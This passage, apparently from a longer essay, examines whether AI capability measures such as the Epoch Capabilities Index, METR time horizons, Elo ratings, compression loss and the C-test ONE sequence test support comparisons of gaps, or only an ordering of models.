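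## Capability indices and time horizons for AI systems

Testers can put the same question to hundreds of AI models as often as they like, so they have far better data on machines than on animals. Abilities correlate across AI models, much as they do across people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers 39 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and reports that a single dimension accounts for most of the pattern in the scores. This is good evidence for a rough common order among current AI models. "Claudiness" is a smaller remaining pattern, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Researchers also use models' positions on the main dimension to judge how fast AI is improving and which new model was a big leap, and those judgments depend on the distances between models as well as their order.

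### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Epoch AI assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b should be about

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer fits these values to all the scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This method applies the Rasch model, with a slope added, to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

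Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty score doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling every score and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, which it does by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. An early version of the index used a different scale, on which the same GPT-5 scored 2.7.

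Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear and says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This is a claim to an interval scale, and the formula makes the claim precise. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the ratio of a model's right answers to its wrong answers on a benchmark by e^(10α), where α is the benchmark's slope, regardless of where the model started. The factor is 2.2 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, and 8.2 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21.

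Equal jumps in ECI therefore multiply a model's odds of solving a puzzle by the same factor, but they can add different numbers of solved puzzles. Going from 140 to 150 should raise a model's ARC-AGI score from 25% to 72%, and going from 150 to 160 should raise it only to about 96%. Someone who cares about the number of puzzles solved will find the first jump about twice as impressive as the second.

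### How the curve sets the gaps

The link function, σ, determines the intervals. Suppose three AI models score 20%, 60% and 90% on the same benchmark. Here are the gaps in their capability under five different link functions, each of which increases with capability.

| Curve | Lower gap | Upper gap | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Normal | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
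| Logistic (Epoch's choice) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Lopsided, slow to reach 100%: exp(−e^−x) | 1.15 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| Lopsided, quick to reach 100%: 1 − exp(−e^x) | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The two gaps are exactly equal on Epoch's curve. On the other curves, one gap or the other is larger, but the same model ranks first on all five.

Data from many benchmarks of different difficulty could in principle favour one curve, just as two puzzles can reveal more about three people than one puzzle can, but in practice the data hardly do. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) cites a comparison from the paper that introduced the index, in which the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% accounted for 86.8%. Epoch's data cover about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, but most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

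All this assumes that every benchmark has the same curve apart from a shift and a stretch. Lewis doubts it. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all turn general capability into a score in the same way, and some of Epoch's own plots look more S-shaped than others. If each benchmark may have its own curve, only order survives, and the proof takes one line. Let g_b be any increasing curve for benchmark b, so that the expected score is g_b(C_m). Take any strictly increasing function f, replace every capability C with f(C), and replace each curve g_b with a new curve that first undoes f and then applies g_b. The new expected score is

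g_b(f⁻¹(f(C_m))) = g_b(C_m),

so it's the same as before. Scores alone can't then distinguish capability from its logarithm or its square.

Even the order of the models depends on which benchmarks the index includes. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On an index of only software benchmarks, Fable leads 167 to 164. This reversal comes from the models' different strengths, so changing the link function can't produce it.

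### Long distances and short ones

Lewis concedes that most reasonable link functions would probably change only the index's finer details, such as the gap between two neighbouring releases, and leave the overall pattern intact. He compares the index to a ruler with badly placed marks. A short length measured with it may be far off, but the errors partly cancel over a long one.

Lewis also found that a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its rank among all models, but two scales can correlate that highly and still have very different gaps. He thinks rank would be a terrible measure of progress, because a company could make progress appear faster by releasing a hundred slightly different models.

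The point about long distances holds up better. In Epoch AI's figures as of September 2026, GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2, Claude Opus 4.5 has 150.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 has 155.0, so the gaps are 23.8 and 5.0 points. If no point between 126 and 155 represents three or more times as much capability as any other, the earlier gap is larger, because it contains more than four times as many points. Even with all three scores at the least favourable ends of their 90% intervals, the earlier gap is still larger in points, at 17.9 against 8.6, and sampling errors are unlikely to combine that way.

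Lee's figures put three models near the frontier at 162 (GPT-5.6 Sol), 164 (Fable 5.1) and 166 (GPT-6 Astra). The two gaps look equal, but scores at this level have uncertainty intervals several points wide, so we can't tell which gap is larger.

Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but on the original index the later step was possibly twice as large. The index's makers suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step less striking, or that the older models' scores were unreliable for lack of data. Both explanations are plausible. Lewis offers a third, that the index's intervals were never guaranteed to match how impressive anyone finds a step. If so, Epoch's description uses "impressive" loosely to mean odds of success on benchmarks.

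### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases the spacing of its scale on how long tasks take people. Its staff time skilled people on software tasks and then give the same tasks to AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they can do (METR, 2026), so the horizon isn't the time a model spends working.

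Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how the calculation works. METR's suite has 228 tasks. Typically about four engineers try each one, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurements and uses an expert's figure instead. It then fits a curve for each AI model:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

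Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon h satisfies log₂ h = α/β. Putting this back into the equation gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β(log₂ h − log₂ t),

which has the same form as Epoch's formula. The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7, for instance, a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

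METR's method has one clear advantage over Epoch's because it measures task difficulty directly, by how long the tasks take people. Epoch has to infer difficulty from the scores, so the link function determines the spacing. If a model's success rate on METR's tasks crosses 50% at one hour, it does so whether the fitted curve is normal or logistic, apart from some fitting error.

Measuring how long tasks take doesn't determine whether to compare time horizons by subtracting minutes or by counting doublings. An increase from one hour to two is larger in minutes than an increase from one minute to 30, but it is only one doubling, compared with almost five.

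Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder for AI than others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They called this a problem of *comparability* and noted that earlier critics of METR's chart had apparently not discussed it.

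In their reanalysis, they also estimated each AI model's ability directly, using a version of the Rasch model. By coincidence, these abilities correlated almost perfectly with the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and better than with their own corrected horizons, because METR's line had averaged over the flat stretch. The logarithm of METR's horizon may therefore be a better measure of a model's ability on these tasks than of the length of tasks it can do. This gives some support to using doublings, although the ability scale itself assumes a logistic curve.

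### Is the latest step always the largest?

Lewis uses two Anthropic models to show how much depends on whether gaps are measured in minutes or doublings. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if capability is proportional to time horizon, this one update was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain was log₂(719/293), or about 1.3.

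The same is true of any quantity that grows exponentially: in any period longer than its doubling time, it gains more than in all of history before. Lewis considers the conclusion about Opus 4.6 absurd and therefore rejects minutes as a measure of capability.

Lewis admits that the example is somewhat unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above trend and the estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the models had nearly exhausted it. On the 80% horizon, which requires more reliable success, the step to Opus 4.6 was only 40% as large as everything before it. But Lewis has other examples, including the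 step from Opus 4.1 to 4.5, which was larger than everything before it on both horizons.

Newer models exceed what the old suite could measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the most that METR could detect. METR then added longer tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from that update that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

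The calculation can be redone with GPT-6 Astra as the latest model, assuming a 40-hour working week. GPT-4 can serve as the starting point, since Nguyen and Fithian give its horizon as 4 minutes.

| Measure | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of human time | 289 | 426 | about 1,700 |
| Doublings of human time | 6.2 | 1.3 | about 1.7 |
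| ECI points | 23.8 | 5.0 | about 11 |

Measured in minutes, each step is larger than everything before it. Measured in doublings or ECI points, the first step is the largest by a wide margin, and the second is about a fifth of the first on both measures. The two measures differ more on the third step, but by then METR had changed its tasks and Epoch had refitted its index, so a perfect match would be surprising.

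In the table, the step from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra is larger than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 whether measured in minutes, doublings or ECI points. This doesn't prove that the later step is larger, since a more unusual scale could still reverse the order, but anyone who denies it would have to reject all three measures.

Counting doublings requires a starting point above zero, because a horizon of zero is infinitely many doublings below any other. The size of "everything before Opus 4.5" therefore depends on the starting point. Starting from a one-minute horizon instead of GPT-4's four minutes would add two doublings to the first step.

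### Why human time may stretch the scale

METR's chart shows exponential growth, and Epoch's shows something close to two straight lines. Lewis thinks they are pictures of the same thing with different vertical axes. His explanation starts with people. The time a person needs, he suggests, grows exponentially with how far a task exceeds their ability:

time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Someone who knows the multiplication table answers 7 × 8 a little faster than a child who has to work it out. On a problem from a doctoral exam in mathematics, that same person might need weeks with a textbook, while a doctoral student needs an afternoon. On this account, each equal step in difficulty that an AI model gains multiplies its time horizon by the same factor. The exponential growth in time horizons would then result from how the time people need rises with difficulty, rather than from anything special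 about AI.

Some evidence supports this. Psychologists usually find that the logarithms of response times follow a bell curve, and a common model treats differences in ability as multiplying the time taken. METR found that its own engineers completed tasks taken from maintaining its code roughly ten times as fast as the people it had recruited. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a particular group of people. If a faster group takes a tenth as long on every task, all comparisons of gaps stay the same, in minutes as well as in doublings, because only the unit has changed. The comparisons might change if METR used one group for short tasks and another for long ones.

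The argument has a gap, though. Saying that time grows exponentially with difficulty requires a scale of difficulty that doesn't come from time. Psychologists take theirs from test models like Rasch's, which treat equal steps in difficulty as equal steps in the log-odds of success. Lewis readily acknowledges that those intervals are assumptions. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the logarithm of time fits well with the log-odds scale, and one could still argue that both scales compress the real differences.

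Lewis considers the possibility that time is the right measure and that our intuitions take its logarithm, roughly as our eyes and ears do with light and sound. Treating twice the task length as twice the usefulness makes some sense, since employers pay by the hour. But on this scale, a pupil who goes from multiplication tables to a doctorate also improves by many orders of magnitude, and an AI model could be 100 times better than the average person at physics and still be nowhere near the best physicist. Horizons also measure usefulness loosely at best. As they rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, METR's studies of working programmers found that AI's effects on their speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

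In the discussion of the essay, one reader said that the puzzle goes away if one takes the logarithm of the horizon, which makes the trend straight. Lewis answered that a logarithmic axis makes a chart easier to read but doesn't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. That seems right. Lewis also worried that almost any test would show exponential progress if its tasks were spread evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take to do them. The reply was that the tasks need only span many orders of magnitude, and that many other benchmarks span a much narrower range than METR's do.

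### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch finds that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. The best models without this feature had gained 6 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR assessment of Anthropic with a similar claim, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The stated range of uncertainty was 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

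Both claims compare gaps, so they require an interval scale, and Epoch's data show how much they depend on it. The record-setting models in the slower trend score from 126 to 138 on the index, and those in the faster trend score from 137 to 162, so the two ranges barely overlap. If each point above 137 counted as 43% of a point below it, both groups would have improved at the same rate, and every model would keep its rank.

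Lewis proposes a reason for such a bend, which would otherwise be arbitrary. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were good at. Testing may therefore have shifted towards the models' strengths just as those models arrived. He found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or twice as steep without a statistical correction that pulls the slopes together. On a steep benchmark, a small improvement in a model produces a large rise in its score. Epoch's formula is supposed to allow for this, but it can separate better models from steeper benchmarks only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same shape of curve.

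METR's results speed up at about the same time, but Lewis thinks this may be the same artefact rather than independent confirmation. METR's suite combines very short tasks, about a quarter of the total, with much longer ones, and progress quickens at roughly the point where models finish the short tasks. Long tasks could well distinguish better between models. A model that gets each small action right 90% of the time completes ten in a row 35% of the time, while a model at 95% completes them 60% of the time, so a 5-point difference per action becomes a 25-point difference over ten actions.

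He also describes an odd result that suggests the two parts don't fit together well. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, even though doing better on easy tasks shouldn't make a model look worse. This happens because a single curve has to fit the short and long tasks together. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

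The acceleration may still be real, and Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. Old benchmarks may have shallow slopes simply because most recent models score near the top of them. The index's shift toward measuring reasoning may also be appropriate, if reasoning matters more at higher levels of capability.

A reader asked what evidence would test the theory. He suggested refitting the index with other link functions, scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, and letting the slopes differ between benchmarks released before and after the model. Lewis expected the acceleration to survive a change of link function and to shrink only a little with older benchmarks. He wouldn't count its survival as strong confirmation that it was real, but he would count its failure to survive as strong evidence against it. This is a little convenient for him. If the acceleration still appears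 when only old benchmarks are used, his explanation that new reasoning tests caused it loses most of its force, even though no such test can rule out a bend shared by all the benchmarks.

If every measure keeps rising, the shape of the curve doesn't matter for many purposes. A company choosing between two models only needs to know which is better. But a forecaster who says that progress has doubled, and extends the line to next year, needs to know how large the gaps between scores are. Epoch warns in its guide to the index that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI, and gives METR's time horizon as an example. When the index was launched, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of that horizon.

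That figure also shows how much the two views of capability differ. If capability is proportional to minutes, and a doubling takes five points, a point near 155 is worth about fifty times as much as a point near 126. But the conclusion that GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was the larger gap assumed that no point is worth three times as much as another. The two assumptions are inconsistent, and the benchmark scores don't determine which to reject.

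### Could people and apes go on these scales?

Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. A chimpanzee would have none, so it would get no ECI. A person could qualify, but her ECI would depend heavily on which benchmarks she took. The index relies on the same benchmarks being hard for different AI models, and different things are hard for people. Lewis expects the common dimension would still appear, but be much weaker, if people took AI benchmarks or AI models took IQ tests.

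A high score on the index also doesn't show that a model can do a person's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Both of the index's anchors are AI models, so no point on the scale marks the level of a competent employee, and a score doesn't show how far a model is from that level.

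METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take people, which makes it more tempting to use for the comparison that Chalmers and others want to make. Lewis puts the 50% horizon of METR's human participants at about 1.5 hours. A chimpanzee can't do any software task, so its horizon is zero. With GPT-6 Astra at 40 hours, the gap from chimpanzee to human is 90 minutes and the gap from human to machine is 2,310 minutes, about 26 times as large. Measured in doublings, the machine is 4.7 above humans and the chimpanzee is infinitely far below them.

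Neither answer is very useful. The chimpanzee's zero shows that METR's tasks don't measure anything chimpanzees do, and any other animal or plant would also score zero. The upper gap does describe how well people and machines did on a particular set of software tasks, but Lewis warns that the 1.5-hour figure doesn't mean the leading models are ten times as good as a software engineer.

### Proposals for better scales

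Elija Perrier's *Towards a Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) outlines a programme for making AI measurement more rigorous, but doesn't provide a finished scale. Perrier distinguishes what evaluators observe directly from what they infer, and stresses that what counts as an AI capability depends on the operations and scales they choose. Evaluators who followed this approach would have to state which transformations of their scores leave a claim about progress valid, though it wouldn't tell them how to find equal intervals.

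*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, a 2025 paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, rates the demands of tasks before measuring the abilities of AI models. A language model uses written rubrics to rate each question's demands on 18 dimensions, such as kinds of reasoning and knowledge, from level 0 to level 5 and above. An AI model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which its success rate falls to half. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, about the same project, the result is a profile of abilities, and the ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its designers intended.

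Fixed rubrics have an advantage over Epoch's method because their levels don't shift when somebody releases a new model or benchmark. Profiles also avoid weighting the abilities. But a rubric only puts demands in order, and the step from level 2 to level 3 equals the step from 3 to 4 only if the rubric's writers had some way of making them equal. Comparing gaps between profiles is safe when one of the gaps is zero, as when two models tie on one dimension and differ on another.

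In 2026, researchers calibrated levels of this kind to the world population, so that a level reflects how few people could succeed. This makes the numbers easy to understand and puts people and machines on the same scale, but it doesn't determine the size of the intervals. If each level up means that a tenth as many people succeed, tasks that a half, a tenth and a fiftieth of people can do are equally spaced, 0.7 levels apart. Converting the same shares into standard deviations on a normal curve, as IQ testers do, gives gaps of 1.28 and 0.77. With about eight billion people alive, the highest level that any person could define is 9.9. The scale therefore can't measure how far above 9.9 a machine is if it does what nobody can do, or how far below zero a chimpanzee is if it fails at what everybody can do.

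Lewis hopes that AI measurement may develop as temperature measurement did, with researchers gradually using rough thermometers to improve the theory and the theory to improve the thermometers. Unlike human subjects, AI models don't get tired, and researchers can reset them or deliberately disable parts of them, which removes one of the obstacles that Trendler saw in psychology. It also means that a tester can give a model the same problem many times, and so could check the cancellation axioms on observed success rates without first grouping test-takers by total score.

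Such a test would need tasks that the models sometimes complete and sometimes fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI model tried one of METR's tasks several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on chance and how long the task takes humans. A table of such results would contain mostly success rates of 0% and 100%, and would give little more than ordinal information.

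## Measures with natural units

Researchers can time a response in milliseconds, count neurons or measure a file in bits without fitting a curve to test scores. They sometimes use such a quantity as a *proxy* for intelligence, as METR does with the time people need for a task. Many proxies have a true zero as well as a fixed unit, so a comparison of two gaps in the proxy is either true or false. Applying that comparison to intelligence requires assuming that minds with more of the proxy are always more intelligent, and that equal steps in the proxy are equal steps in intelligence.

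### Reaction times and neurons

In a simple reaction-time test, people press a button as soon as a signal appears, while in a choice test they press whichever button matches the signal. Ian Deary and colleagues gave both tests to 900 Scots aged 56 and reported in 2001 that faster people tended to score higher on an intelligence test. The correlation between reaction time and intelligence score was −0.31 for the simple test and −0.49 for the choice test, which had four buttons.

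Milliseconds form a ratio scale, but correlations of this size don't even establish a reliable order, since the two tests would rank about one pair of people in three differently. The problem is obvious with machines, since a photocell, which nobody considers intelligent, reacts to light in a few thousandths of a second, faster than any person.

Brain measures look more promising. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. She estimated the chimpanzee's neuron count from data on other primates.

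| | Mouse | Chimpanzee | Human | Mouse to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume (cm³) | 0.4 | 400 | 1,350 | +400, or 1,000 times | +950, or 3.4 times |
| Neurons (billions) | 0.07 | 28 | 86 | +28, or 400 times | +58, or 3.1 times |

Subtracting cell counts makes the gap between humans and chimpanzees larger than the gap between chimpanzees and mice, but dividing them makes the chimpanzee-mouse gap more than a hundred times the human-chimpanzee gap. Counting cells therefore doesn't resolve Scott Alexander's puzzle about relative brain size.

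Neuron counts also fail to rank species by intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, 171 billion more than a human. If neuron count measured intelligence, and differences in count matched differences in intelligence, elephants would be further above us than we are above mice, which would meet Chalmers's standard for superintelligence. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, and elephants fall well below humans if one counts only neurons in the cerebral cortex. But the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice the human number. Someone who keeps changing which neurons to count until humans come first is relying on a ranking she had before counting.

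### Predicting text

Bits can measure how well someone predicts. Suppose a predictor reads a text one character at a time and gives each possible next character a probability. If the character that comes next had probability p, the predictor's loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3. The average loss is also how many bits per character the text would take up if compressed using those predictions. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) puts the best compression programs of that time at about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people at about 1. Language models have since achieved a lower loss than people.

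A gap in loss has a clear meaning, since an improvement of half a bit per character saves 500 bits on a passage of 1,000 characters. But equal savings can require very different amounts of understanding. The mathematician Claude Shannon calculated in 1951 that a predictor that treats all 26 letters and the space as equally likely loses 4.76 bits per character, while one that uses only the frequency of each loses 4.03. That gain of 0.73 bits requires only a list of 27 numbers. The gap between the programs of 2007 and people was smaller, at half a bit, but closing it required a better grasp of arguments and of the world.

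Loss also can't fall below zero, which settles some claims about gaps too easily. A chimpanzee can't read, so we can give it the 4.76 bits of blind guessing. People, at 1 bit, are then 3.76 bits ahead of chimpanzees, and no machine can be more than 1 bit ahead of people. That limit comes from how little of English text is left to predict and is no evidence of a limit on minds. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, adds that loss was a good guide to the abilities of early language models but no longer is, because developers now train models further after they have learned to predict text and let them reason before they answer.

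### Win odds

Games give a unit that doesn't depend on reading. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a model that gives every player a positive strength s, with

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

The odds of A beating B are then s_A to s_B, so strengths form a ratio scale. Chess ratings, which bear the name of the physicist Arpad Elo, are logarithms of these strengths:

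R = 400 log₁₀ s + constant

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of 10 to 1 at any level of play, so ratings form an interval scale. The choice of 400 is a convention. The Elo formula is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a test item.

Players can check the model, because it implies that odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1, A should beat C at 12 to 1, or 92.3% of the time. The normal curve that Elo originally used gives 93.5%. When results follow this rule, steps of equal odds add up to larger steps. Fechner never showed this for his just noticeable differences.

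The distances between ratings still depend on the game. If players decided half of their games by tossing a coin, nobody could win more than 75% of the time, so no player could be more than 191 points above another, and the multiplication rule would fail. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so a careful child is level with the best possible machine. *Universal Intelligence* discusses a proposal to rate AI systems through paired contests on a broad range of tasks and judges it incomplete, because somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one matters.

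### Years of development

Another approach is to measure a level of intelligence by how hard it is to build a machine that reaches it. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applies this measure to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hofstadter. If the village idiot and Einstein are close together, machines should advance quickly from one's level to the other's.

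In several games, AI programs took decades to cross much of the human range of skill. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. Checkers programs took about forty years to go from the level of a respectable amateur to world class, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took two or three years just to go from the level of a weaker champion to beyond that of the best one.

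AI Impacts also answers Yudkowsky's argument from the similarity of human brains by pointing out that harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if brains were very hard to improve. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design. Even a brain-dead person may have nearly the same brain structure as a living one.

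This is good evidence that the human range was not narrow for those games. It is weaker evidence about how that range compares with the distance from a mouse to a human, or from a rock to a mouse, which is the comparison AI Impacts wants to make. Nobody has a figure for those distances. Programs played master-level chess before any robot could move around like a mouse, so there are no dates from which to calculate them. AI Impacts also warns that most of its examples are board games.

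Development effort has no formal unit either, and the obvious candidates give different results. Suppose a chess program gains 750 points in twenty years and another 750 in the next twenty, while computing power doubles every two years. Each gain took ten doublings, but the second took 1,024 times as much raw computing power as the first. Years are a reasonable unit for forecasting when a machine will arrive, but two levels may be years apart because the problem was hard or because few people were working on it.

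### C-test ONE

Hernández-Orallo, who studies the measurement of machine intelligence, aims directly for a ratio scale. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test, in which people continue series of letters, and calculated the difficulty of each series mathematically. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that in preliminary experiments, people's results correlated with both the calculated difficulties and their IQ scores. C-test ONE, from 2026, applies the idea to language models.

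The mathematics starts from *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. The computer scientist Leonid Levin added the time that the program runs:

Kt(x) = min over programs p of [length of p + log₂(steps p takes)]

Levin also described a general search that runs many programs at once and gives more time to the shorter ones. It finds a solution within about 2^length × steps, and the logarithm of this bound is Kt. Each extra bit of difficulty therefore doubles the number of steps the search may need.

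In C-test ONE, a "program" is a description in ordinary language, and a language model is the *reference machine* that runs it. The description's length in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to its words given the start of the sequence. The steps are the tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model processes to reach the answer.

One sequence takes terms in turn from Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 visible terms include only four tastes. With the hint "basic tastes", the reference machine went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste and failed. With "5 basic tastes", it got everything right. The item's difficulty is 41.8 bits, the sum of 31.6 bits for that hint and log₂ 1,184 = 10.2 bits for the 1,184 tokens the model used. Several of the models that later took the test made the same mistake about the fifth taste.

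Another language model wrote 151 sequences, and a series of checks removed the bad ones. An item is valid if its rule gives the same terms each time, and 107 of the 151 were valid. An item is unquestionable if no rival rule of similar complexity continues it differently. It is certified if the reference machine can continue it correctly given some description. The later checks depend on the reference machine, and Hernández-Orallo used three small ones.

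| Reference machine | Unquestionable | Certified | Correlation of difficulty with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | −0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | −0.53 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | −0.72 |

Twelve models then took the test, from the small OLMo-2-7B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. A model had to give the next five terms correctly. A model's ability is the difficulty, in bits, at which its fitted success rate is 50%.

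Unlike the Epoch index, C-test ONE can assign a difficulty to an item that no examinee has solved. The hardest certified item is at 380 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only two of the ten items above 190 bits on most of its attempts.

The correlation of −0.79 is strong, and it strengthens to −0.84 without a few items that turned out to have a simpler reading. But it is a rank correlation, so squaring every difficulty would not change it. It supports the order of the items but gives no evidence about their spacing. Several cruder measures also order the items fairly well. The number of characters in the original description gives a correlation of −0.68, and leaving the running time out of the measure gives −0.78.

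### Are the bits a ratio scale?

For evidence about spacing, Hernández-Orallo compares abilities measured with the three reference machines. If all three measure ability on a ratio scale, their results should differ only by a constant factor, as kelvin and rankine do, without the additional offset between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The abilities of the twelve models correlate at 0.985 or more between any two machines, and straight lines fitted to each pair have intercepts of +7, +1 and −3 bits, all compatible with zero. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs more bits to describe the same items. Without the two weakest models, which are near zero under every machine, the correlations fall to between 0.94 and 0.98, and the intercepts become less certain.

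He rightly calls this "just an empirical check". It is evidence against an offset, but it can't show that bits are better than bits squared, because if one set of abilities is k times another, their squares are also proportional, by a factor of k², and so are their square roots. The argument for bits comes from Levin's theory of search.

Even the zero point is partly a convention. Counting characters instead of tokens, at about four characters per token, would add 2 bits to log₂ of the steps for every item. This would be a negligible change for a model at 160 bits, but it would raise OLMo-2-7B from 9 bits to 11.

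The published curves also allow a direct test of gap comparisons. Each ability below is the midpoint between the difficulty where a model's curve crosses two thirds and the difficulty where it crosses one third.

| Reference machine | OLMo-2-7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9 | 87 | 160 | 78 | 73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 121 | 239 | 110 | 118 |
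| Phi-4-reasoning | 9 | 78 | 152 | 69 | 74 |

The lower gap is larger under one machine and the upper gap is larger under the other two, so we can't tell from this test which is larger. The test works better when the gaps differ more. With GPT-5 nano in the middle instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, the lower gap is at least twice the upper one under all three machines.

These comparisons are in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of search steps. If the gaps are measured in steps instead, the top gap is always by far the larger, just as it is when METR's time horizons are measured in minutes rather than doublings. Bits and steps are both natural units in Levin's theory.

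The results give moderate support to a ratio scale of difficulty for sequence problems and to a scale of language models' ability to solve them. They don't yet support a scale of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo tested no humans or animals on C-test ONE, and many items require knowledge of English and Western culture, such as the words of the Gettysburg Address. A chimpanzee would fail them all, as it would fail METR's software tasks.

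### A universal measure with a ceiling

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence for any possible agent. In their definition, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and the environment may be a maze, a game or anything else that a computer could simulate. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

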